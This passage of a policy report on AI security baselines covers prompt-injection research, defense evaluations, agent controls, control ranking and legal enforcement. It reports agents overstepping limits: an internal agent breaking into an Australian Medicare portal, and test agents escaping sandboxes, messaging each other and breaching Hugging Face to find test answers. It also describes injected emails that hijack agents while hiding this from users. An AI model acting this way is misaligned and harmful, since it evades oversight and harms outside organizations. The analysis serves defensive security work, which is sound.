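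Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give priority to their own instructions. David C thinks these measures are worth using because they make attacks harder, but the underlying technology doesn't distinguish between data and instructions. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully prevented in the way that SQL injection can be. He is especially wary of products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection, and of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

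He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so designers should assume the trick will sometimes work and limit the damage. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

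This argument applies to current models, and someone might yet invent one that keeps instructions and data apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even that might not be enough, because an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden action looks legitimate, and a defender who tightens the rules will block legitimate requests. Suppose an email says that a supplier has changed its bank account. The email contains only information and no command, but an agent that acts on it might pay the next invoice to a thief. An agent that ignores all such emails will fail to pay suppliers who really have changed banks.

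### How defenses hold up against determined attackers

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually test a defense against a fixed collection of old attacks. The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defense, using automated search and a competition with over 500 participants. They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

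Two of the defenses emphasize the trusted text by marking or repeating it. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail, not how little computing power that would take. A typical criminal might succeed much less often.

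*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models acting as agents. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. Participants controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page, and had to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, they also had to keep the agent's final answer from giving the user any sign that something was wrong.

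Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, 8,648 times in total. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate matters when attempts are easy to repeat. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 139 emails to have an even chance of at least one success, compared with about eight at 8.5%.

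Real attackers would often have a harder time than the participants, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the participants had to succeed with a single message, without building up an attack over several exchanges. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are dated.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review of the wider research, similarly finds evidence that defenses reduce the risk, but no general solution. It also notes that the studies use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. A drafter therefore can't simply look up the best defense and require it.

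### What NIST's mathematical result proves

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the agency, that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement.

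Vassilev treats every prompt as a string of text. An organization has a policy that forbids some prompts, and a "checker" that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. He first assumes that prompts can have any length. The number of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence. The main argument has four steps:

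1. Choose a large number, n. Only finitely many computer programs have a length of n or less, and each prints at most one forbidden prompt. Infinitely many forbidden prompts therefore need a program longer than n to print them.
2. Suppose the checker could verify this fact for one of those prompts. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that prompt, and print it.
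3. The search program would be short. It has to contain the number n, but writing down a number takes little space. A million, for example, takes only 20 binary digits.
4. A program much shorter than n would then have printed a prompt that only a program longer than n can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the fact, even though it is true.

A second theorem covers real models, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, but there are far too many to test, and there are far more possible attacks than rules in a policy.

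The proof supports NIST's conclusion less strongly than the announcement suggests. The fact the checker can't verify is about the length of the program needed to print a prompt, not about whether the policy forbids that prompt. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but he doesn't show how this follows from the checker's limit. A filter that blocked every prompt would let no attack through, although it would also make the model useless. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues are better evidence that fixed defenses fail in practice.

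NIST takes the proof as a reason to abandon "one and done" security, in which a company tests its defenses once and then relies on them. Vassilev recommends that companies keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find a working prompt, so each update can make their search harder. Vassilev hopes that finding a new attack will eventually take more resources than attackers have.

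A baseline could turn this advice into deadlines that an auditor could check. For example, it could require a company to search for new attacks every month and to update its defenses within two weeks of finding one.

Vassilev counts approval procedures among an AI system's guardrails, but his theorems are about judging prompts. A mail server that requires an employee's approval before sending a file doesn't have to judge the prompt.

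### Limits enforced outside the model

Most guidance on agents now recommends limits of this kind, including the CIS guides. The fullest government text came out on May 1, 2026, from six security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) includes these measures:

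- A separate identity for each agent, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register. Other systems should deny access to any agent or key that isn't in the register.
- Narrow permissions that expire when the job is finished. Systems should check them before each action, because an attacker can exploit an old approval that the agent still holds.
- Human approval for actions that have a large effect or are hard to reverse. The designers or operators decide which actions these are, and the agent has no say.
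- Logs that the agent can't change. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.
- A way to interrupt a task while it is running, and to undo its effects afterwards.

David C relays a rule for setting permissions that came from an online discussion between two developers. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A company wouldn't let a stranger search its payroll system, so an agent reading an email from a stranger shouldn't be able to search it either. The rule makes agents less useful, since much of their appeal comes from combining outside messages with internal information.

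The six agencies also recommend some measures that depend on a model, such as a second agent that checks new tasks against the company's policy. An attacker may be able to fool both agents with the same text. A baseline can include such checks as an extra layer, but they shouldn't replace a limit that works when the model fails.

The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Dziemian and colleagues note that organizations already use agents in healthcare and finance. A baseline that assumed everyone followed the agencies' advice would therefore leave out the uses that most need controls.

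The technical details of agent identity are also unsettled. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, that asked for views on basic questions such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether an agent's identity details should last only as long as a task, and how to revoke its keys. The center has since released a summary of the comments but no finished guide, and its page *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as "Soliciting Comments". A drafter can now require a separate identity for every agent but has no NIST standard to cite on how to create one.

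### A complete control for an email agent

Suppose an agent reads an employee's mail, searches the company's documents and writes replies. A stranger's email could cause it to send out the salary file. The control below would prevent that in most cases. Its figures are examples that a drafter would need to test.

| Part | Text of the control |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The agent may send a message outside the company only after its user has approved that exact message. The mail server enforces this and shows the user the actual recipients, text and attachments. |
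| Measurable condition | The agent has its own mail account. The server blocks every outside message from that account that has no matching approval. Each approval covers one message, expires after 15 minutes and becomes void if the message changes. The account can't create approvals, add forwarding rules or edit logs. No message leaves the account more than 60 seconds after an administrator suspends it. |
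| Test | Log in as the agent and try to send 20 outside messages with approvals that are missing, expired or for a different message. Try to add a forwarding rule and delete a log entry. The server must block all of these. Then approve several messages, suspend the account while it is sending them, and time the last one. |
| Evidence | The server's settings, the account's permissions, a log of all approved and blocked messages with the approver's name, and dated test results |
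| Residual risk | A user who approves without reading, harmful messages inside the company, harmful actions other than sending mail, another way out such as a web browser, or a flaw in the mail server |

The auditor runs this test by logging in as the agent, on the assumption that an attacker already controls it. The auditor doesn't have to fool the model, so the result doesn't depend on how good the auditor is at writing attacks, and two auditors should reach the same answer.

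The server has to display the message itself because the agent's description could be part of the attack. In the competition's winning attacks, the agent often gave users a normal-looking summary while doing something else.

This control would miss the attack in one of the competition's scenarios, where the injected text is an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No message leaves the company, so the mail server has nothing to block. A second control could stop the agent from marking messages as read, or have the mail program show the user new messages in a list that the agent can't edit.

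Approvals also take time. If the agent writes 60 outside replies a day and the user spends 20 seconds on each, that adds up to 20 minutes, and many people would soon start approving replies without reading them. The company could reduce the number of approvals by following the rule about dropping privileges. A reply wouldn't need approval if the agent wrote it in a separate session with access only to that sender's messages and public information, and could send it only to that sender. An auditor could check this exception by trying to open an internal file from such a session.

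### A vague version, and how it fails

A committee might prefer a shorter control: "Organizations should maintain appropriate human oversight of email agents and take reasonable measures against prompt injection."

Suppose a company responds by telling the agent in its system prompt to ask before sending anything sensitive, buying a filter, and having a manager read a weekly report on the agent's activity. One auditor might accept this and another might not, because the control's wording supports either decision. Then a stranger's email persuades the agent that the user has already given permission, and the agent sends the salary file, which the manager discovers only when reading Friday's report.

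The company can still say that it complied, because "appropriate" doesn't specify which actions need approval and "oversight" can include reading about an action after it has happened. "Reasonable measures" doesn't require another safeguard that works when the filter fails.

Adding a required percentage to a control wouldn't necessarily help. Two of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke would have come close to meeting a requirement to block 99% of prompt injections if they had been tested only with a fixed set of attacks. The result also depends on which attempts the tester counts. In the larger competition, about 3% of all attempts succeeded, but the rate was 13% among the quarter that participants submitted for judging. A control that sets a percentage should therefore also specify how many people attack the system, for how long, what they know about its defenses and what counts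 as an attempt.

### Two incidents from 2026

In both of the following cases, an agent broke into an outside organization's systems without any attacker telling it to.

On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes documents tabled in parliament, which indicate that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance program, where it read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

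A separate identity for the agent wouldn't have helped, since the flaw in the portal let it in without an account. A list of permitted websites might not have helped either, because the agent got in through the portal's public reporting interface, which a medical researcher could have good reason to use. An alert on the agent's earlier failure was more likely to have helped. David C recommends monitoring failed actions because attackers usually need several tries, and the same applies to an agent looking for a way in. Pausing any agent after it tried to reach non-public data might have stopped this one before it reached the portal.

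OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past runs. It emailed the agency responsible for the portal 29 days later, and staff there noticed the message almost 36 hours after that. The prime minister said an investigation would look into why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A baseline could require companies to tell the owner of an affected system within a set time after discovering the problem.

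The other, much larger incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes were connected to an internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. Agents used the service to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

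Several controls could have made a difference:

- Isolation: the company could have supplied packages from a store with no outside connection. Agents might still have found flaws in the store, but it would have given them no route to the internet.
- Limits on effort: the agents responsible were mostly ones using an extremely large amount of reasoning. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A cap on the effort per task would have ended many of these attempts early.
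- Monitoring: OpenAI already had a system that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it didn't run on these tests. OpenAI believes its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be a little flattering, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.
- Authority to stop: one team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the package service in July didn't know how serious this was. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

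The package service was the most important failure because it connected the isolated machines to the outside. This mistake seems easy to repeat. OpenAI has described separate incidents in which a misconfigured environment let models reach the public internet during tests by outside partners. A baseline could require staff to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before every test, including through each service the sandbox can use. This check would catch simple errors but not unknown flaws.

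Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off for the July tests, so the tests didn't reflect normal use. The Medicare agent also lacked the safeguards of public models. This is a reason to extend a baseline to internal testing, since a control that applied only to released products would have covered neither incident.

### When the company replaces the model

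Test results for one model are a poor guide to how the next will perform. In the competition, the most vulnerable model failed 17 times as often as the most robust one, and a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to attack. A company that upgrades to a more capable model could therefore make its agent easier to hijack.

A model's behavior also depends on the software and instructions around it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would break into infrastructure during the same kind of test. Adding ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. A company that changes its system prompt may therefore need to repeat its tests even if it keeps the same model.

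A baseline could require every test report to record the model version, the system prompt and the list of tools. If any of these changed, the results about the model's behavior would expire, and the agent would lose its riskier permissions until it passed the tests again. An auditor would compare the versions in the report with those in the agent's log. Customers who rent a model would need a contract that stops the supplier from changing it without notice, and the previous version should stay available in case the new one fails.

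Limits outside the model are more likely to keep working when the model is replaced. The mail server in the example blocks an unapproved message whichever model wrote it. But a more capable model may find a flaw that the old one couldn't. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July incident, but the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. A large increase in capability is therefore a reason to test the outside limits again, with attackers at least as skilled as the new model.

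Most companies couldn't afford to run a large attack test for every new model. The 2026 competition took three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. It makes more sense for the supplier to pay for the test and publish the results for each version, and for the customer to repeat only the checks on its own mail server and permissions. Dziemian and colleagues hope to run new competitions every quarter, which would give suppliers results from a common test to report.

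## Ranking controls and measuring whether they work

A company that fine-tunes a model and runs agents could easily need 20 new controls, and few companies can adopt that many at once. Whoever drafts a baseline has to rank them, ideally using evidence of how much harm each prevents. For ordinary security, CIS, insurers and researchers have collected such evidence. That evidence is weaker than the established frameworks' reputation suggests, and an AI baseline shouldn't have to meet a higher standard.

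### How CIS decides what comes first

CIS sorted its safeguards into the three implementation groups by cost and difficulty, with the cheapest and easiest in IG1. A safeguard in IG3 may therefore stop more attacks than one in IG1. CIS uses its Community Defense Model to find out how much protection IG1 provides. The model continues the early drafters' practice of choosing defenses based on known attacks.

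The model relies on ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against ordinary computer systems. Version 2.0 works in four steps:

1. Use industry reports to choose the five most common types of attack. CIS chose malware, ransomware, web application hacking, misuse of access by insiders, and targeted intrusions.
2. List the ATT&CK techniques that attackers use in each type.
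3. Match each technique to the safeguards that defend against it. In version 1.0, according to Inside Cybersecurity, CIS did this by going through the mitigations associated with each technique.
4. Count the techniques that have a match.

| Techniques counted | Covered by IG1 (56 safeguards) | Covered by all 153 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Those used in the five attack types | 77% | 91% |
| Those used in ransomware attacks | 78% | 92% |
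| Everything in ATT&CK | 74% | 86% |

IG1 has 37% of the safeguards and provides about 85% of the coverage for the five attack types. The other 97 safeguards add only 14 percentage points, which is a good argument for starting with IG1. CIS's Curtis Dukes told Tripwire that the analysis drew on 35 sources of threat data.

### Why coverage isn't the same as prevention

A company that covers 77% of attack techniques won't necessarily prevent 77% of breaches. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and the company has completely blocked a random 77% of all techniques. If the attacker knows only one technique for each step, the chance that all five are unblocked is 0.23 to the fifth power, or less than 0.1%. If the attacker can choose among six techniques at each step, the chance of finding an unblocked one at every step is about 31%.

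The count also gives every technique the same weight, although attackers use some far more than others. Attackers got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 31% of the more than 22,000 breaches in Verizon's annual study, and by abusing login credentials in 13% (CIS, 2026). A company could have high coverage because it blocks ten rare techniques, yet be poorly protected because it leaves its software unpatched.

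A safeguard also gets credit even if companies carry it out badly. In Verizon's data, organizations fully fixed only 26% of critical vulnerabilities in 2025. Other safeguards get too little credit. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense* explains that inventories of devices and software may not appear in ATT&CK as defenses, even though other safeguards depend on them.

In June, CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026) announced that version 3.0, due this year, will also account for when in an attack each safeguard acts. That should help companies stop attacks early, but measuring how well the safeguards prevent attacks requires data on what happened to companies with and without them.

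### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

The best-known figures of that kind come from Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the UK government launched in 2014. It has five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, access control and malware protection. Companies assess themselves for the basic certificate, and independent testers check their systems for Cyber Essentials Plus.

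NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* describes how the agency chose the controls. The agency wanted to stop attacks from the internet by people using publicly known tools. Outsiders suggested many additions. The agency considered whether each would make a tangible difference against that threat, knowing that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive, and kept the original five.

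Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites NCSC figures, based on 2022 data, that certified organizations made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page now gives the figure as 92%, without explaining how it was calculated. If uncertified organizations made 100 claims, the same number of certified ones would make 20 by the first figure but eight by the second.

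Neither figure shows how many claims the controls prevented, because organizations choose whether to get certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organizations have certificates, out of more than five million that could. Suppose careful firms make two claims per 1,000 firms each year and careless firms make ten. If every certified firm is careful, but only a tenth of the others are, certified firms will make 78% fewer claims per firm than the others even if the certificate does nothing.

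The real effect is probably well above zero, but the evaluation found signs of this kind of selection. Certified organizations said they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. They also rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organizations that had never been certified. Pye Tait Consulting warns that its survey of certified organizations was not a random sample and that it couldn't check in detail how similar the two groups were.

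On the day the evaluation came out, a UK minister said in a speech that organizations requiring the certificate from their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". In the evaluation, only 8% of organizations that used the scheme this way had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% said it was too hard to tell. The minister may have had other data, but the survey is poor support for the claim.

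Researchers have also tested the five controls without using claims. A 2019 study randomly sampled 200 known vulnerabilities, of which 137 applied to the small companies it considered. The controls fully mitigated 69% of these and partly mitigated another 29%. But the researchers assumed that companies install updates promptly, and real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) examined a smaller number of real incidents in detail. It found that the controls would have stopped most of them early, but that once an attacker was inside, companies also needed other measures, such as logging and monitoring.

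### Insurers' data on individual controls

Claims data can also help rank controls. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compares the insurance broker's claims records with questionnaires that its US and Canadian customers filled in about their own security. A higher score means a control was associated with a larger reduction in claims. Hardening (removing unneeded functions and tightening settings) scored 5.58, close management of administrators' accounts 2.92, monitoring of individual computers 2.23, staff training 1.76 and email filtering 1.56. Multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, scored lowest at 1.44.

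The result for MFA is surprising because Microsoft found that it reduced the risk of an account being compromised by 99%. Woods and Seymour discuss this conflict in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies that compared security measures with what happened to real organizations. Microsoft studied individual accounts, while Marsh studied whole companies, and a company may have turned MFA on for most of its accounts but not all. Marsh's customers may also face more capable attackers. MFA's effect also can't be separated from other differences between companies. In another study, companies with MFA were less likely to pay a ransom, probably because they were better run, since MFA does nothing to help a company recover its files.

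The 18 studies contained 128 variables, which were too different to combine into one score. Woods and Seymour therefore looked for measures that ranked highly in study after study. Reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that an attacker can reach) came first, followed by fast patching. In the insurer Coalition's data, companies using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

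Woods and Seymour acknowledge most of the review's weaknesses. Few of the studies were designed to show cause and effect. Many measured only what a scan from the internet can detect, so controls inside a company got less attention. Eleven of the 18 studies came from industry, and both reviewers work for Coalition. Even so, they recommend routine maintenance over products, which is reassuring given how many of the studies came from companies with a commercial interest.

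They conclude that how well a company carries out a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. For example, companies with backups were no less likely to pay a ransom, but companies that were able to recover their data paid in 65% of incidents, compared with 84% for the rest. An AI baseline should therefore require a company to show that it can restore its model from a backup, not just that it has one.

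Woods and Seymour argue that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. That seems too strong for controls that include a measurable condition. For example, a rule that a mail server must block every unapproved message already specifies how well the control has to work.

### Problems inside the standards themselves

A company can also follow a standard perfectly and still be insecure because the standard is flawed. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues went line by line through three US standards for protecting federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid, looking for anything that could still go wrong under complete compliance. After dropping any issue they disagreed on, they were left with 148.

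Four compliance experts then reviewed 49 of the issues. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, called ten plausible and rejected three. Stevens and colleagues had deliberately picked more of the serious issues for review, so the same proportions may not apply to the other 99. The experts also worked with these standards for a living, which could have made them reluctant to find fault.

Common problems included unclear division of responsibility and vague deadlines, like the open-ended scanning interval in NIST's outline. A drafting group could ask a few outsiders to repeat this exercise before publishing a baseline. It should also give readers a way to report flaws later, because Stevens and colleagues found that none of the three standards had a clearly defined process for this.

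### What the records of AI attacks contain

Established frameworks depend mainly on experts matching defenses to known attacks. Some correlations between controls and outcomes came years later. The first insurance claims figure for Cyber Essentials, for example, covers a year when the scheme was already eight years old. Since it would be unfair to reject an AI baseline for lacking proof that it prevents breaches, a reasonable standard is that its drafters match each control to an attack and explain how common they think that attack is.

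MITRE ATLAS makes it possible to match controls to attacks. It is modeled on ATT&CK and lists techniques and mitigations for AI systems, along with case studies. MITRE labels real attacks as incidents and demonstrations as exercises. Among the roughly two dozen case studies published by 2024, exercises outnumbered incidents by about two to one, so a ranking that counted them all equally would mostly reflect researchers' interests. Several of the incidents began with ordinary failures, such as an exposed server or a malicious software package.

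The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, is much larger, with more than 1,000 incidents by 2025. It covers all kinds of harm, including car crashes, wrongful arrests and scams that use faked voices. Attacks on AI systems are a small minority of the entries. Most entries come from news stories, which rarely mention the controls a company had in place.

MITRE also started a scheme in 2024 that lets organizations report AI incidents confidentially and receive anonymized reports from others. Members may learn more from these reports than from the press, but outsiders can't use them to check a ranking of controls.

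Many attacks never reach any of these records. Ransomware victims know they were attacked because the attacker demands money, but a company may never notice that someone has copied its weights or planted a backdoor. OpenAI found its agent's break-in at the Australian health portal only by reviewing billions of past runs. Companies have little reason to report attacks that failed, although failed attacks are the best evidence that a control works. Incident counts also leave out the number of companies that used the same technology without trouble.

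CIS describes the recommendations in its AI guides as "prioritized", but their order can't be based on version 2.0 of its Community Defense Model, because the five attack types in that model don't include prompt injection or data poisoning.

### Four controls against five techniques

The example below shows how much a ranking of controls depends on knowing which attacks are common. Its percentages are invented, and each is the share of otherwise successful attacks that a control would stop.

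| Control | Prompt injection | Stolen agent key | Altered tool | Altered model file | Poisoned public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of risky actions, enforced outside the model | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow permissions that expire | 40% | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Signature checks on tools and model files | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| Tested filters on training data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

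If the drafter only counts techniques, as CIS does, approval and permissions tie with five each, signature checks have two, and filters have one. To estimate the attacks prevented, the drafter also has to assume how often each technique occurs. Suppose that 100 attacks would otherwise succeed, in one of three mixes:

- Company A mainly uses agents. It faces 50 prompt injections, 20 stolen keys, 15 altered tools, 10 altered model files and 5 cases of poisoned text.
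- Company B downloads many models from public sites. In the same order, its numbers are 15, 15, 20, 40 and 10.
- Company C trains on text from the web. Its numbers are 5, 15, 5, 15 and 60.

At Company A, for example, approval stops 35 of 50 prompt injections (70%) and 10 of 20 attacks with stolen keys (50%). It also stops six attacks that use the other three techniques, for a total of 51.

| Control | Attacks stopped at A | Attacks stopped at B | Attacks stopped at C |
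|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 51 (1st) | 29 (3rd) | 20 (3rd) |
| Permissions | 42.5 (2nd) | 32 (2nd) | 21.5 (2nd) |
| Signature checks | 16.5 (3rd) | 46 (1st) | 16 (4th) |
| Filters | 2 (4th) | 4 (4th) | 24 (1st) |

Each company has a different top-ranked control. Filters rank last at one company and first at another, although a count of techniques would always put them last. Permissions rank second at every company, so a drafter who didn't know which mix was right could sensibly require them of everyone. Requirements for the other three controls could depend on what a company does with AI.

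The order can also change once a company has adopted one control. With approval in place, 49 attacks still succeed at Company A. If the controls work independently, permissions would stop about 20 of those and signature checks about 13. Permissions are still the better second choice, but their lead over signature checks shrinks from 26 attacks to fewer than seven.

Cost could change the order again. At Company A, approval stops about three times as many attacks as signature checks, but if signature checks cost less than a third as much, they stop more attacks per dollar. CIS's practice of starting with cheap measures would then favor them. The example also counts all attacks as equally harmful, although one theft of a leading model's weights could do more damage than hundreds of misdirected emails.

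### Ranking with thin data

Until better records exist, a drafter has to get the numbers in such a table from several places. Experts can estimate them, but the survey of AI security priorities by Gekker and colleagues showed how easily one vote can change a ranking. Narrower questions would help. Incident responders could estimate how often each technique occurs, and people who test systems could estimate how well each control works. Both groups should give ranges, so the drafter can check whether the ranking stays the same at both ends of the ranges.

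Red-team tests can replace some of the guesses about how well controls work. Testers could attack the same email agent with and without enforced approval and compare how often they succeed. These tests can't show how common an attack is, because the testers are hired to attempt it. The competition to hijack agents provides a lot of evidence about how often prompt injection works, but almost none about how many criminals use it.

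Data on ordinary breaches can help estimate how often some attacks on AI systems occur. Model weights sit on servers, and agents log in with keys, so Verizon's breach figures are a reasonable starting point for both. They support ranking fast patching near the top for any company that stores weights. No ordinary breach is similar enough to the poisoning of public text to provide an estimate for it. The figures for ordinary breaches also change, since exploiting vulnerabilities has only recently become the most common way in.

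A ranking made from such estimates needs a date for its next revision. The three years between the last two versions of the CIS Controls would be too long, because AI agents could change greatly in that time. The owner of an AI baseline could review the ranking every six months and publish the assumed frequencies with it, so that anyone with better data could challenge a particular number. Companies also need some stability, so the owner could reorder the controls more often than it rewords them.

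The owner could also start collecting evidence immediately. Companies that adopt the baseline could report every incident in a standard form that lists which controls they had, when each last passed its test, and which attacks the controls blocked. Woods and Seymour suggest a public database of this kind for ransomware.

Reports alone wouldn't remove the selection problem that affects Cyber Essentials. A government could remove much of it by offering to pay for companies' first assessments and choosing among the applicants by lottery. Careful companies would then be spread across the winners and losers, and the government could compare incidents in the two groups. If 1% of companies normally had an incident each year and the baseline halved that, a one-year trial would need about 4,700 companies in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. That may be feasible for businesses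 that use agents, but there are far too few developers of leading models for such a trial, so their controls will have to depend on tests and expert judgment for much longer.

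## Auditing compliance and making a baseline binding

A baseline changes little if companies can ignore it without consequences. NIST and CIS can't punish anyone for ignoring their frameworks. Companies follow the frameworks partly because buyers, insurers, courts and legislators refer to them, and any of these groups could do the same for an AI baseline.

### How a voluntary text gains force

Procurement is the most direct way to make a baseline binding, since a buyer can put almost any requirement into a contract. The UK government requires Cyber Essentials certificates from suppliers for some of its contracts. The Pentagon requires contractors that hold certain sensitive information to meet NIST's SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements derived from SP 800-53.

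Congress has told the Pentagon to extend this approach to AI. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover risks such as insider threats, tampering and data poisoning, and build on existing frameworks. If the Pentagon writes requirements that an auditor can check, suppliers will have a strong reason to meet them. Suppliers may then find it easier to apply the same controls to their other customers' systems.

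Insurers can charge less to companies that hold a certificate, or refuse to cover those that don't. One candidate for AI is AIUC-1, an agent certification from a company that also insures agents. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, recently agreed to pair it with SOC 2, a common type of audit report on a service company's controls. The pairing includes quarterly technical tests of the agents.

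Courts use frameworks as evidence of reasonable care. Following normal industry practice helps a company's defense but doesn't guarantee it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive forecasts, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. In a lawsuit over a hijacked agent today, one side's expert could cite the CIS guide and the other's could cite NIST's draft Profile, and the judge would have no accepted text for deciding between them.

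Some states have reduced this uncertainty for ordinary security. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a company sued over a data breach has a defense if it followed a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework, such as the Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 or the CIS Controls. When a framework is revised, companies have a year to conform to the new version. A 2025 Texas law protects qualifying businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages. Those with 20 to 99 employees qualify by following IG1, the first CIS implementation group.

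These laws would probably not help a company whose model was poisoned, because they concern breaches of personal data. But Texas also has an AI law, in force since January 2026, that offers a defense to companies that substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework for managing AI risk. NIST's profile covers the responsible use of generative AI in general and has few security controls an auditor could test. Still, the Texas law shows that legislators are willing to name an AI framework before the field has settled on one.

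| Route | What it names for ordinary security | What it could name for AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | SP 800-53, SP 800-171, Cyber Essentials | Individual controls, such as a list of tools an agent may use |
| Certification | ISO 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001, mostly about management |
| Insurance | Cyber Essentials | AIUC-1, for agents |
| Courts | Any accepted framework, as evidence of care | Several texts that opposing experts can dispute |
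| Safe-harbor laws | Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, CIS Controls | NIST's generative AI profile, as in Texas |

Procurement is the easiest to use now, since a buyer can copy a single well-written control into a contract without waiting for a complete baseline. A safe harbor needs more care because it takes away part of a victim's claim in exchange for better security, so the text it names has to deliver that security.

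### The June order and the unpublished framework

The federal government's first major step in 2026 was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

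Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory license for new models.

The order doesn't specify how developers should protect their weights or training data. It mentions cybersecurity and insider risk in this section only as conditions on the government's access to the models. It gives NIST a minor role. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director.

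The White House presented the finished framework to companies on August 4 but decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models.

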